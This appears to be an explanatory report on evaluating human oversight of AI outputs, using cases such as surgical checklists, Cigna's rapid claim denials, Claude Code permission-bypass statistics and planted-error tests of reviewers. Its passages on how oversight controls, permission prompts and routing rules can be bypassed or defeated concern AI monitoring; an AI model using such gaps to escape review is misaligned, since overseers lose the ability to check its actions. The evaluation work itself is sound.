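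McKenna, in *Validation of the Instructional Consultation Teams Level of Implementation Scale-Revised*, compared coded audiotapes of school consultation sessions with interviews held after the cases had ended, and likewise found no significant discrepancy on any of 23 items. Fidelity was high in both sources, however, so the interviewees had little room to exaggerate it.

The design of the questions probably explains part of the difference. The MindOut form asked about particular activities right after the session. By contrast, in a Finnish evaluation, *Let's Learn About Emotions Program*, every teacher reported "always" or "mostly" going through the lesson content systematically. Observers of 17 lessons saw teachers complete 82.3 percent of the checklist items on average, with a range from 63.2 to 100 percent. "Mostly" could describe nearly any lesson in that range, so the teachers' answers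 were consistent with the observations but too vague to show which lessons scored lowest.

Training may also help. McLeod and colleagues cite research, including work by Fallon and colleagues, suggesting that training teachers to assess their own delivery can improve accuracy, although training did not produce agreement in the McLeod study itself. An agency that wants usable self-reports should therefore ask a caseworker straight after the claim, "Did you open both payslips before saving your view?" It will learn very little from an annual survey question about whether staff "carefully review AI recommendations". Staff are also less likely to answer honestly if a "no" leads to a reprimand.

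### When a signed checklist stands in for the check

Surgery has the closest well-studied parallel to an AI reviewer's sign-off. In 2009 researchers published a study of a 19-item surgical safety checklist, supported by the World Health Organization (WHO), and many hospitals then adopted versions of the checklist. Operating teams go through the items before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Most items require people to confirm something aloud or tell each other about a risk, and in many hospitals someone then marks a form that is supposed to show the conversation took place.

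In a Colorado survey, over 90 percent of responding hospitals said they had introduced the surgical safety checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers to watch 854 operations at ten hospitals in the state for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015). The observers were generally operating room staff who had no part in the operation, so their presence would not seem odd, and they scored the checklist without the team's knowledge.

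Before the incision, teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in 95 to 99 percent of operations. Team members introduced themselves in only 30 percent of operations, discussed the anesthesiologist's concerns in 39 percent, and discussed expected blood loss in 19 percent. Before anesthesia, teams reviewed the required items for fewer than half of patients, and three hospitals completed this part 5 percent of the time or less. Only 71 percent of observers reported that physicians took an active part.

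Some of these omissions may have been harmless, since colleagues who operate together every day do not need to introduce themselves. Biffl and colleagues suggest that anesthesiologists may have done some checks in the holding area, where the observers could not see them. Observation can therefore understate fidelity when part of the work happens out of the observer's view. For example, an evaluator watching a caseworker's screen would miss the caseworker reading a printed file.

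Biffl and colleagues also summarize studies that directly compared records with observation. In 2012, Levy and others found that staff had documented the pre-incision part of the checklist as complete in 100 percent of cases, but teams had skipped most of the items or not carried them out as designed. In a British study of 294 operations at five hospitals, checklist use was 95 percent according to administrative audits. Observers saw active participation in 73 percent of the operations and heard teams communicate all the information in only 55 percent.

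Even without observers, the measured compliance rate can depend heavily on what counts as "done". Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected records of 8,622 operations from twelve hospitals and counted a section of the checklist as applied if staff had completed at least one item in it. By that definition, teams applied the sections 91 percent of the time on average. The average was 81 percent when only complete sections counted. Teams applied all three sections, at least partly, in 79 percent of operations.

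The 81 percent is probably too high. Two of the hospitals, which performed 27 percent of the operations, had no category for a partly completed section, so some incomplete ones may have counted as complete. The hospitals that used the category defined it differently, and some used it for checklists just because they lacked a signature. Nobody outside the hospitals checked the records against what happened in the operating room. Fridrich and colleagues warn that high compliance rates can create a false sense of safety.

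An AI review form can be even less informative than a paper checklist. If the agency's software will not send a refusal until the caseworker ticks "I have reviewed this file", every refusal sent through the form will have a tick, so an evaluator cannot use the ticks to distinguish a careful office from a careless one. The tick may still be useful as a reminder or for holding someone responsible later.

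### How observers change what they see

People often work more carefully when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. To reduce it, Biffl and colleagues used familiar staff as hidden observers. They also introduced no training or new checklist beforehand, so the teams had no new initiative to respond to.

Managers sometimes want observation to change behavior. De Fazio and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which observation followed by feedback to the teacher raised fidelity from 9–37 percent to 60–83 percent. Feedback probably caused much of the increase, so the study does not show what observation alone would have achieved. It does show that observation with coaching can improve practice, which makes it a poor way to measure what people do without it. An agency that wants a baseline should withhold feedback until it has one.

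Hidden observation would be harder to justify in a benefits office. Caseworkers may reasonably object to secret monitoring, privacy or employment law may restrict it, and an agency that gets caught will find it harder to get honest self-reports afterward. Agencies can also use software logs to estimate how observation changes behavior, because the logs record activity whether or not an observer is present. Suppose caseworkers open the full file before recording a view in 90 percent of claims on days when an observer visits, but in only 60 percent on similar days without a visit. The observer's scores would then describe how caseworkers work while being watched, and the agency should not report them as ordinary practice.

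The comparison is fair only if caseloads are similar on observed and unobserved days and caseworkers do not choose when the observer comes. It can also help the agency find causes. Caseworkers who reach 90 percent under observation evidently know the procedure and can follow it, so more training is unlikely to help much. The agency should look instead at what changes during visits, such as whether caseworkers let other duties wait while the observer is there.

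### What each kind of evidence shows about an AI review

For the agency's five-step procedure, the likely sources of evidence have different limits:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tick box | Someone using the caseworker's account stated that the review took place | Whether it did |
| Written reason | The writer had a particular fact and rule at hand | Whether the caseworker found the fact in the file, and whether it influenced the decision |
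| Event log | Which documents the caseworker opened, when the score appeared, and when the caseworker saved a view and a decision | Whether the caseworker read the documents, and what happened on paper or by phone |
| Screen recording | How the caseworker moved through the file, and what they compared or copied | What the caseworker thought, and whether they were looking at the screen |
| Interview | How the caseworker understands the rule, and why they skip or change steps | How often they do so |

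A written reason used to be fairly good evidence of effort, since it is hard for a caseworker to name the March payslip without having seen it. It is weaker evidence if the caseworker can ask an AI tool to summarize the file or draft the sentence. The reason would still pass step 4 of the scoring sheet, which covers only its content. The evaluator needs the log or a recording to find out where the sentence came from.

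Logs have less obvious faults. Software may open every document automatically when a caseworker selects a claim, and the log may record that the caseworker opened them. Two caseworkers may share a login. A timestamp may show when the server saved an entry, not when the caseworker made it, which matters a great deal when a rule requires the view to come before the score. Before relying on a log, the evaluator should process a few test claims, deliberately skipping some steps, and check that the log shows the omissions.

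It is usually most practical to check the logs for every claim and use more labor-intensive methods, such as observation and interviews, for a few. Suppose the system flags 400 claims in a month, and caseworkers tick the box for all of them. The log shows that they opened every document before saving a view in 300 of the claims. An evaluator watches screen recordings of 40 of those 300 and finds that in 30 the caseworker paged through the evidence, while in the other 10 they opened the documents in quick succession and went straight to the form. If the 40 are typical, caseworkers appeared to read the whole file for about 225 of the 400 claims, or 56 percent. Interviews about the remaining claims might show that some caseworkers read files on paper, which would raise the figure, or that they had stopped opening documents that load too slowly.

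### Studying what overseers of AI agents do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give one of the first accounts of how people oversee AI agents at work. They interviewed 17 developers, mostly experienced programmers, who used agents to write software. In interviews of about an hour, they asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run. They did not begin with a definition of oversight or ask whether the developers complied with a policy.

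The developers restricted what an agent could do, planned the task with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Some reviewed thoroughly, and one described reading and approving every line. But instead of doing a full review, many checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

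That last case would pass on a scoring sheet that asks whether the developer reviewed every line. An ordinary approval log would not reveal the problem either, and it was discovered only because someone asked an open question. An evaluator can use such answers to improve the measurement. If developers often rely on test results, for instance, the log should record whether they opened the changed code or only the test report, and the instrument should state whether a test report is enough.

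The interviews are still self-reports, so they cannot show how often developers use each shortcut, and nobody checked the answers against what the developers did on screen. The accounts of shortcuts are fairly believable because people have little reason to make themselves sound less careful than they are. Claims to have read every line call for more caution. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is one reason they saw little need to watch the agents work. Developers who leave an agent running for hours may oversee it differently.

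### What a useful log would hold

Many AI systems keep only the final text or the final decision, so an evaluator cannot tell what the reviewer changed. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for recording joint work by people and AI agents. The version they published in June 2026 is a draft for experiments and early pilots. When a reviewer changes an agent's output, the record would include

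- the reviewer's identity,
- a reference to the version that the agent produced,
- an itemized list of the changes and the resulting text,
- the reviewer's reason and the policies it relies on, and
- the time.

An optional field records whether the reviewer improved the wording of the agent's decision or replaced it with a different one. Without it, many small corrections and one reversed refusal could look alike in the statistics. The format also distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from one who never responds. A system that stores both as "no action" would treat a careful caseworker who says "I can't judge this medical evidence" the same as one who ignored the queue.

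CHAP's log is append-only, meaning that participants can add entries but not edit old ones. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's content. If an employee rewrote last month's reasons before an audit, the hashes of the altered entries would no longer match the ones stored in the entries that followed. But matching hashes show only that nobody has altered an entry since its creation, not that the reason a caseworker originally typed was true. Shahid and colleagues leave it to organizations and regulators to decide whether such a record is sufficient evidence for any particular law.

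The format records the most detail when a reviewer changes something. The most worrying cases are often those where the reviewer approved the output unchanged, because there is no list of changes to examine and a careful approval can look the same as a careless one. The benefits agency's log would therefore also need to show, for every flagged claim, when each document opened and whether the caseworker or the software opened it, when the caseworker saved the first view, when the score appeared, and when the supervisor received any disagreement. It should also record the AI system's version and the score the caseworker saw, so that a later update does not change what the evaluator finds.

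A log this detailed tracks individual employees closely, so the agency should limit who can read it and how long it keeps the entries. Once caseworkers learn that the log counts opened documents, some will click through all of them without reading, which will make the log look better without improving the reviews. Comparing a few screen recordings with the log every month or two would help the agency notice this.

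## What coverage, review time and override rates can and cannot show

Few managers will read a log this detailed line by line. They are more likely to look at three numbers calculated from it: coverage, the time spent on each review, and the override rate, which is the share of reviewed AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. These are easily collected proxies for what a manager wants to know, which is whether reviewers examine the AI system's outputs and stop the wrong ones. The numbers can reveal some failures to do that, but very poor reviewing can also produce good numbers.

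### Coverage and its denominator

The denominator for coverage is every case that needed review, including any that never entered the review queue. The software's count of cases in the queue is readily available, but it may leave some of these out.

Suppose the benefits agency's queue received 400 claims last month and caseworkers reviewed all 400. The dashboard shows 100 percent coverage, but the AI system's scoring log lists 440 claims above the threshold. Forty never reached the queue, perhaps because a file transfer failed one night. True coverage was 400 out of 440, or 91 percent, and the agency may have sent refusal letters to the other 40 people without anyone looking at their claims.

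The denominator therefore has to come from outside the queue. One source is the scoring log. Another is the mailing system, which would show refusal letters for claims missing from the scoring log. The evaluator should match individual claim numbers instead of comparing totals. If the queue also contained 40 claims that didn't belong there, both totals would be 440, and comparing them wouldn't reveal that other claims were missing from the queue.

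A high overall coverage rate can also hide uneven review. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from hiring in *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. If 20 of 200 applicants get the full review and 180 are rejected with a click, the software will still record a human decision for all 200. Evaluators can catch this by counting only cases in which the reviewer took the prescribed steps and by calculating coverage separately for favorable and unfavorable outcomes.

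### How routing decides what people see

The agency's rule covers only flagged claims, so even an accurate coverage figure leaves out the rest. If the agency raised the threshold and the number of flagged claims fell from 440 to 100, caseworkers could easily review all 100. Coverage would rise to 100 percent, but people would look at far fewer of the system's outputs.

The technical setup can also change how many outputs go to human review, even when the threshold stays the same. For *Beyond accuracy*, Louise Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. All eight were about equally accurate, matching human coders' topics for 68.2 to 70.3 percent of the questions. Yorke then tested a hypothetical rule that would send any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a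 person. The rule flagged 0.9 percent of the outputs in one version and 41.0 percent in another.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many errors would have reached a reviewer. In the standard version, the rule flagged 36.0 percent of outputs. Accuracy was 69.6 percent overall and 83.6 percent among the unflagged outputs, so about two thirds of the wrong labels were flagged. In the version that told the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9 percent of outputs, so reviewers could have seen at most about 3 percent of the wrong labels. In either version, a public body could truthfully report that its staff had reviewed every flagged output.

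The step-by-step result has a partly technical explanation. Yorke's procedure read the confidence score at one position in the model's text, and when the model reasoned first, that position could come before its final answer. The result therefore shows that a routing rule can fail because of a detail most managers would never think to check, but not that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so the test covers only what would have reached them, not what they would have done with it.

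An agency can guard against this by reporting, alongside its coverage figure, the share of all outputs that a person sees. It can also have caseworkers review a few randomly chosen unflagged claims each month.

### Permission prompts that never appear

With AI agents, the user often controls the routing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Users can switch these prompts off or write rules that approve certain commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from August, reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. As of June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved commands in the shell, the text interface through which a program can delete files or install software.

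Most of those rules were broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent pre-approved an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, because an agent allowed to run any Python program can do almost anything it could do from the shell. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

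Suppose a company requires a person to approve every command that changes a file, and its developers behave like these users. A dashboard built from the prompts could show that developers answered every one, even though a quarter of sessions produced none. Coverage of commands might be well below 75 percent, since an agent that never has to wait for approval can do more work. If a session without checks runs three times as many commands as an ordinary one, half of all commands will run without a prompt. Pre-approval rules would lower coverage further in the remaining sessions, but Anthropic's figures can't show by how much, because they are counts of users, not commands.

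Using these settings doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. Claude Code offers them openly, and a developer may have good reason to skip the prompts in an isolated test environment where the agent can't damage anything important. Whether a setting counts as a failure of fidelity depends on the company's procedure. To measure coverage, the company should check how many of the commands in the agent's execution log had a matching human approval.

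Since August 14, new sessions on several Claude Code plans have started by default in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode also suspends the broadest pre-approval rules, so the classifier now checks commands that those rules used to let through. Fewer actions reach a person, and the mix is different from before. A company that compares its developers' approval rates from June and September may therefore be comparing responses to different kinds of prompt.

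### What review time can rule out

A very short review can prove that nobody read the file. The benefits agency could time a few experienced caseworkers on test claims to find the shortest time anyone needs to open the documents and locate the relevant facts. If that takes at least 60 seconds, a caseworker who finishes a claim in 8 seconds can't have done it. Before drawing that conclusion, the evaluator has to add up all the time the caseworker spent on the claim, including earlier visits to the file, and check whether the caseworker read the file on paper.

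A long review proves very little, since a file can stay open through a phone call or a lunch break.

Averages can also hide rushed reviews. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest mean review time per case as one indicator of "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. But suppose a caseworker approves 90 refusals in 10 seconds each and spends 48.5 minutes on each of the other 10. The mean is a respectable five minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* instead compares the median with the time available for the decision. The median here is 10 seconds, which exposes the rushing, but it would not do so if the caseworker rushed only 40 of the 100 claims. The share of reviews that took less than the minimum is a safer measure, since it would be 90 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the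 second.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-known example of impossibly short reviews comes from health insurance. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

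According to internal documents and former employees, Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses it would accept as grounds for paying for certain tests and procedures. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged mismatches. Cigna's medical directors, the doctors responsible for these decisions, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took 10 seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

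The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is an average, calculated by dividing the doctors' total time, about 100 hours, by the 300,000 denials. It is so low that the doctors could have read very few of the files carefully. Even if they had spent all of their time on one claim in every hundred, they would have had two minutes for each of those and none for the rest. A measure of coverage based on signatures would still have shown that a doctor had signed every denial.

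One of those denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna considered "not medically necessary". The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One reversal doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, and neither would the number of appeals, because Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal. At that rate, 10,000 wrong denials would lead to 500 appeals.

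Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) described the process as simple software that matches billing codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies such a claim. The process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna automatically paid most claims that went through it, and the denials made up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims.

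Some of these points matter for judging how much harm the process did. A patient who has already had a test is better off than one who can't get it, although van Terheyden still received a bill. Cigna may be right that the software wasn't AI, but a doctor who signs off on a program's output has the same task however the program works. The 1 percent figure doesn't show whether doctors read the files, because 300,000 denials would be less than 1 percent of any total above 30 million claims whether they read every file or none. Cigna's statement gave no alternative figure for review time.

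### Targets that limit review time

Managers can also cause short reviews by setting time targets. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, a Cigna medical director, reviewed cases that nurses had recommended for denial or were unsure about. Her role resembled that of someone checking an AI system, although the recommendations came from people. Cigna's dashboards for early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, which is a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others said it was the most they were supposed to take.

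The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage. The reporters found that they could reproduce it exactly for 87 percent of the doctors by multiplying the number of cases by the time allotted to each type and dividing by the hours worked. For a doctor who does nothing but four-minute cases, the formula reduces to

score = 4 / (average minutes per case)

A doctor who takes eight minutes scores 50 percent. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70 percent, which by this formula means averaging no more than about 5.7 minutes on such cases. An output target therefore limits review time, even if no policy mentions a limit.

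Some of the mistakes Day caught were easy to miss in a quick review. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. In another, the nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound, but the patient's injury was to the hip. The time Day spent finding such errors lowered her score, and nothing on the dashboard credited her for them. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions and said nobody would tell her.

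Cigna disputes much of this account. It said that its doctors are not allowed to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation, that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and that the reporters' copy was inaccurate. It also denied that handle time affected pay, although in a 2019 email Day's boss had listed transaction volume among the factors in raises and bonuses. Cigna said that denials take longer than approvals because they need more review and paperwork, while Day and another former medical director said that, to deny a case, doctors could simply paste in the nurse's wording.

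An evaluator should find out about any targets for review time before interpreting review times. If most reviews in an office take just under four minutes, the work may need that long, or reviewers may be working to a four-minute target. Setting a minimum time wouldn't solve the problem, because a reviewer can meet it by leaving the file open.

### What goes into an override rate

Override rates seem more informative than time, because a reviewer who rejects an output has at least made a decision. The approval rate is the remainder, so a 3 percent override rate is the same as a 97 percent approval rate. But the override rate combines three separate quantities. Let

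- e be the AI system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong,
- h be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, and
- f be the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

Wrong outputs that the reviewer stops make up a share e·h of the total. Acceptable outputs make up a share 1 − e, and the reviewer rejects a fraction f of them. Adding the two kinds of rejection gives the override rate:

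r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Suppose 4 percent of an AI system's outputs are wrong, and two reviewers each check 10,000 of them.

| | Better reviewer | Worse reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (h) | 50% | 15% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 1% | 2.5% |
| Wrong outputs stopped | 200 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Acceptable outputs rejected | 96 of 9,600 | 240 of 9,600 |
| Override rate (r) | 2.96% | 3.00% |

A manager would see an override rate of about 3 percent for both reviewers. Yet the worse reviewer lets through 340 wrong outputs to the other's 200, and rejects more than twice as many acceptable ones.

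Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. The better reviewer's override rate would fall from 3 to about 2 percent if the AI system's error rate halved, or if the reviewer began catching only a quarter of the errors instead of half.

False alarms can also fall because the reviewer has better information. *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026) classified the reasons that language models acting as overseers gave for 934 false alarms. When excerpts of the evidence had no label showing which option they described, the models raised 592 false alarms, and in about 60 percent of these they complained that they couldn't match excerpts to options. With labels, that complaint disappeared and false alarms fell to 342. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a caseworker might reject a correct recommendation because a payslip has no visible date. Clearer files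 would then both lower the override rate and improve the oversight.

If the organization has a separate measurement of the AI system's error rate, the formula gives an upper limit on the catch rate. The number of false alarms can't be negative, so the catch rate can be no higher than r divided by e. If the system is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers override 3 percent of its outputs, they are catching at most 30 percent of the errors, and possibly far fewer. The error rate has to be measured independently of the reviewers' own decisions, because reviewers who miss most errors would make the system look more accurate than it is.

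Checking whether past overrides were correct also helps. About 68 percent of the better reviewer's overrides stopped a real error, compared with 20 percent of the worse reviewer's. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend monitoring this "override quality". It shows how many errors the reviewer stopped, but not how many got through, because those are among the outputs the reviewer approved.

### Reviewers who never override

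*Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes a stricter view of the override rate, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". Whether that is true depends on how many cases the operator has reviewed.

If an AI system is wrong 1 percent of the time and its errors occur independently, the chance that 100 cases contain no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Among 30 perfect reviewers, who catch every error and never raise a false alarm, about 11 would therefore have no overrides after handling 100 cases each. A manager who disciplined those 11 would be punishing them for luck and teaching the others to reject an output occasionally to be safe.

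An absence of overrides becomes more suspicious as the number of reviewed cases grows. If a system is wrong 1 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer has about a 5 percent chance of finding nothing to override in 300 cases, and less than a 1 percent chance in 500. If the system is wrong 4 percent of the time, the chance is below 2 percent after 100 cases. An organization should therefore calculate how many overrides to expect before it treats their absence as suspicious.

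A long record without overrides doesn't establish that the reviewer skipped the work. The reviewer may have read every file and then trusted the machine each time. The agency would need to respond differently to these two problems, but the override rate can't distinguish them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists the override rate as one of several indicators, along with how often reviewers catch planted faults.

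### Approved prompts and rejected plans

A high approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence that users are approving by reflex. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and argues that such a high rate suggests many are clicking through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users who rejected 3 percent would be overriding 30 times as often as necessary, and at most one in 30 of their rejections could have stopped a dangerous command.

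The same users reject plans much more often. When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, they reject it 39 percent of the time, which makes it hard to argue that people accept whatever the software proposes. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which the user can compare with what they wanted, and plans come up far less often than requests to run a command. Anthropic says that developers can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from prompts.

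However, rejecting a plan is often a different kind of decision, because a user might turn down a safe plan when they prefer another design or forgot to mention a requirement. A rejection may therefore reflect a change of mind more than a caught error. The gap between 39 and 3 percent suggests that users pay more attention to plans, but it can't show that they are better at spotting dangerous ones. Anthropic, which was promoting an automated replacement for the prompts, had more direct evidence of weak reviewing from a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

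### What reviewers believe about the source

A reviewer's catch rate isn't fixed, either. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a score of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The score was always wrong, because the work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. The teachers could work out the right score from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, then measured how far the teacher's own score was from the deserved one.

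When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI system had given it than if they thought a colleague had. Their final scores were on average 1.59 points from the correct score with the AI label and 1.39 points with the colleague label. After statistical adjustment the difference was 0.30 points, which made the gap to the correct score 22 percent larger for the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

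This survey covered only one exercise, the teachers had nothing at stake, and real grading is less clear-cut. Still, the finding is a concern for the benefits agency, whose caseworkers look mainly for wrongful refusals, which are harsh errors. It also means two AI systems with the same error rate could have different override rates because one makes more harsh mistakes, or because reviewers have heard that it is clever.

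Goulas and colleagues could measure the quality of each correction because they knew the right answer. An override rate would have missed most of what they found. If a student who deserved an 8 was given a 5, it would count changes to 4, 6 and 8 equally. Every score in this experiment needed correcting, so leaving one alone was always wrong. In ordinary work, most outputs are acceptable, and extra overrides can easily do harm.

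*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made predictions about defendants. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. They could have matched it by accepting every recommendation, so on balance their overrides made the predictions worse. The review also cites several studies that found frequent overrides of AI recommendations. In some of this research, Black convicts received longer sentences, which suggests that racial bias may have caused some of the overrides. A high override rate in a court could therefore reflect bias rather than independent judgment.

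### When only disagreement needs a reason

The design of the review form can also change the override rate. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on and how. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Privacy International argues that this pushes busy officials to accept recommendations.

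According to the Home Office, quoted in the ICO's response to a complaint about the disclosure, a member of staff considers every recommendation and there are "no targets" for how many they accept or reject. But rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work. If an explanation takes six minutes, an official with doubts about ten cases can save an hour by accepting them all. Privacy International did not publish acceptance rates, so nobody outside the Home Office can tell how strongly the form affects decisions. The rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because they would reflect both what officials thought of the recommendations and how much they wanted to avoid the paperwork.

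It is reasonable to ask people to explain a rejection, because this may deter them from overriding a good recommendation out of habit or prejudice, which would lower the false-alarm rate. But it may discourage them from acting on a justified doubt, which would lower the catch rate. Either effect would lower the override rate, so a fall in that rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

When officials have to explain only their disagreements, an auditor can also read only why they rejected recommendations, and has no record of why they accepted the others, which include every error they missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. But reviewers who agree most of the time will be tempted to paste in a stock sentence, and writing reasons leaves them less time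 to read files. A short reason that names one fact from the case, as in step 4 of the benefits agency's procedure, is probably a fair compromise.

The agency's procedure still has a similar bias in step 5, which sends every disagreement to a supervisor but no agreements. A caseworker who wants to avoid the supervisor's attention can record "refuse" as the first view and not change it. The agency could also send the supervisor a random sample of agreements. If caseworkers disagreed with the system on 20 of 400 claims and the supervisor also reviewed 20 of the other 380, each agreement would have about a 5 percent chance of review. Caseworkers would still have an incentive to agree, but the supervisor would begin to see some of the errors they had approved.

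## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An override rate counts both justified and mistaken rejections, but a planted-error test can separate them. The evaluator puts known mistakes into a reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer stops. If caseworkers reject 9 of 12 planted errors, their catch rate on those errors is 75 percent. Nobody can calculate this rate for ordinary cases, because there is no complete list of the wrong outputs. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends the test to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard.

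### Designing the test

At the benefits agency, the AI system flags claims for refusal, so an error is a flag on a claim the agency should pay. The evaluator can base planted errors on overturned refusals, complaints and known software faults. Some of these errors should be subtle. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, reports a survey in which 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

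The reviewer must also be able to find the error in the material provided. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyze 95 failed runs of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Failures like these make fair tests because a reviewer could catch the error from the record. If nothing in a claim file contradicts the flag, a caseworker can review the file properly and still accept the flag.

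Planted cases are more useful when built in pairs. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), a small test of a chatbot's judgment about chemistry results, recommends starting with a verified case and changing exactly one fact. The agency could write two versions of a fictional claim. In one, the March payslip shows earnings above the limit, so the flag is correct. In the other, the earnings are below the limit and the flag is wrong. If different caseworkers see the two versions, any consistent difference in their decisions probably comes from the payslip.

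The evaluator needs many different errors, because repeated tests of the same few give less evidence than the number of tests suggests. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran AI code reviewers three times on each of eight cases. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. The difference looked statistically significant (p = 0.017), but it missed the usual threshold of 0.05 once Kwon accounted for the repetition (p = 0.0625). Likewise, an evaluator who shows one planted claim to 30 caseworkers learns much less about their reviewing in general than about how they handle that claim.

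Next, the evaluator decides how often planted errors appear. Twelve a month, added to the agency's 400 real claims, would make up about 3 percent of the queue. A higher rate gives results sooner, but it takes up more staff time and makes errors seem more common than they are.

Caseworkers should not be able to tell a planted claim from a real one. The planted claim needs a plausible claim number, ordinary-looking scans and an entry in every database that a careful caseworker might consult. Otherwise the most thorough caseworkers will discover the test. The software should assign planted claims at random, and as few colleagues as possible should know which claims are planted.

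A planted error must not do any harm if the reviewer misses it, which is a good reason to invent claimants instead of putting false flags on real people's claims. The agency should block the planted claim numbers in its mailing and payment systems, and check that the block works before the test begins. It also has to keep these claims out of its coverage and override statistics. Soon after caseworkers decide a planted claim, the agency should tell them it was planted, so that they don't waste time on follow-up such as trying to reach a fictional employer.

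The evaluator should record what the reviewer noticed as well as the final decision. A caseworker might reject a wrong flag for an unrelated reason, or spot a problem but handle it badly. The chatbot in Lavinda's test identified a mistake in an experiment's units but kept a conclusion that no longer followed.

The test also needs controls, which are planted claims with correct flags. Without them, a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. The evaluator should make the controls in the same way as the planted errors, so that caseworkers can't identify the errors by a slightly artificial look.

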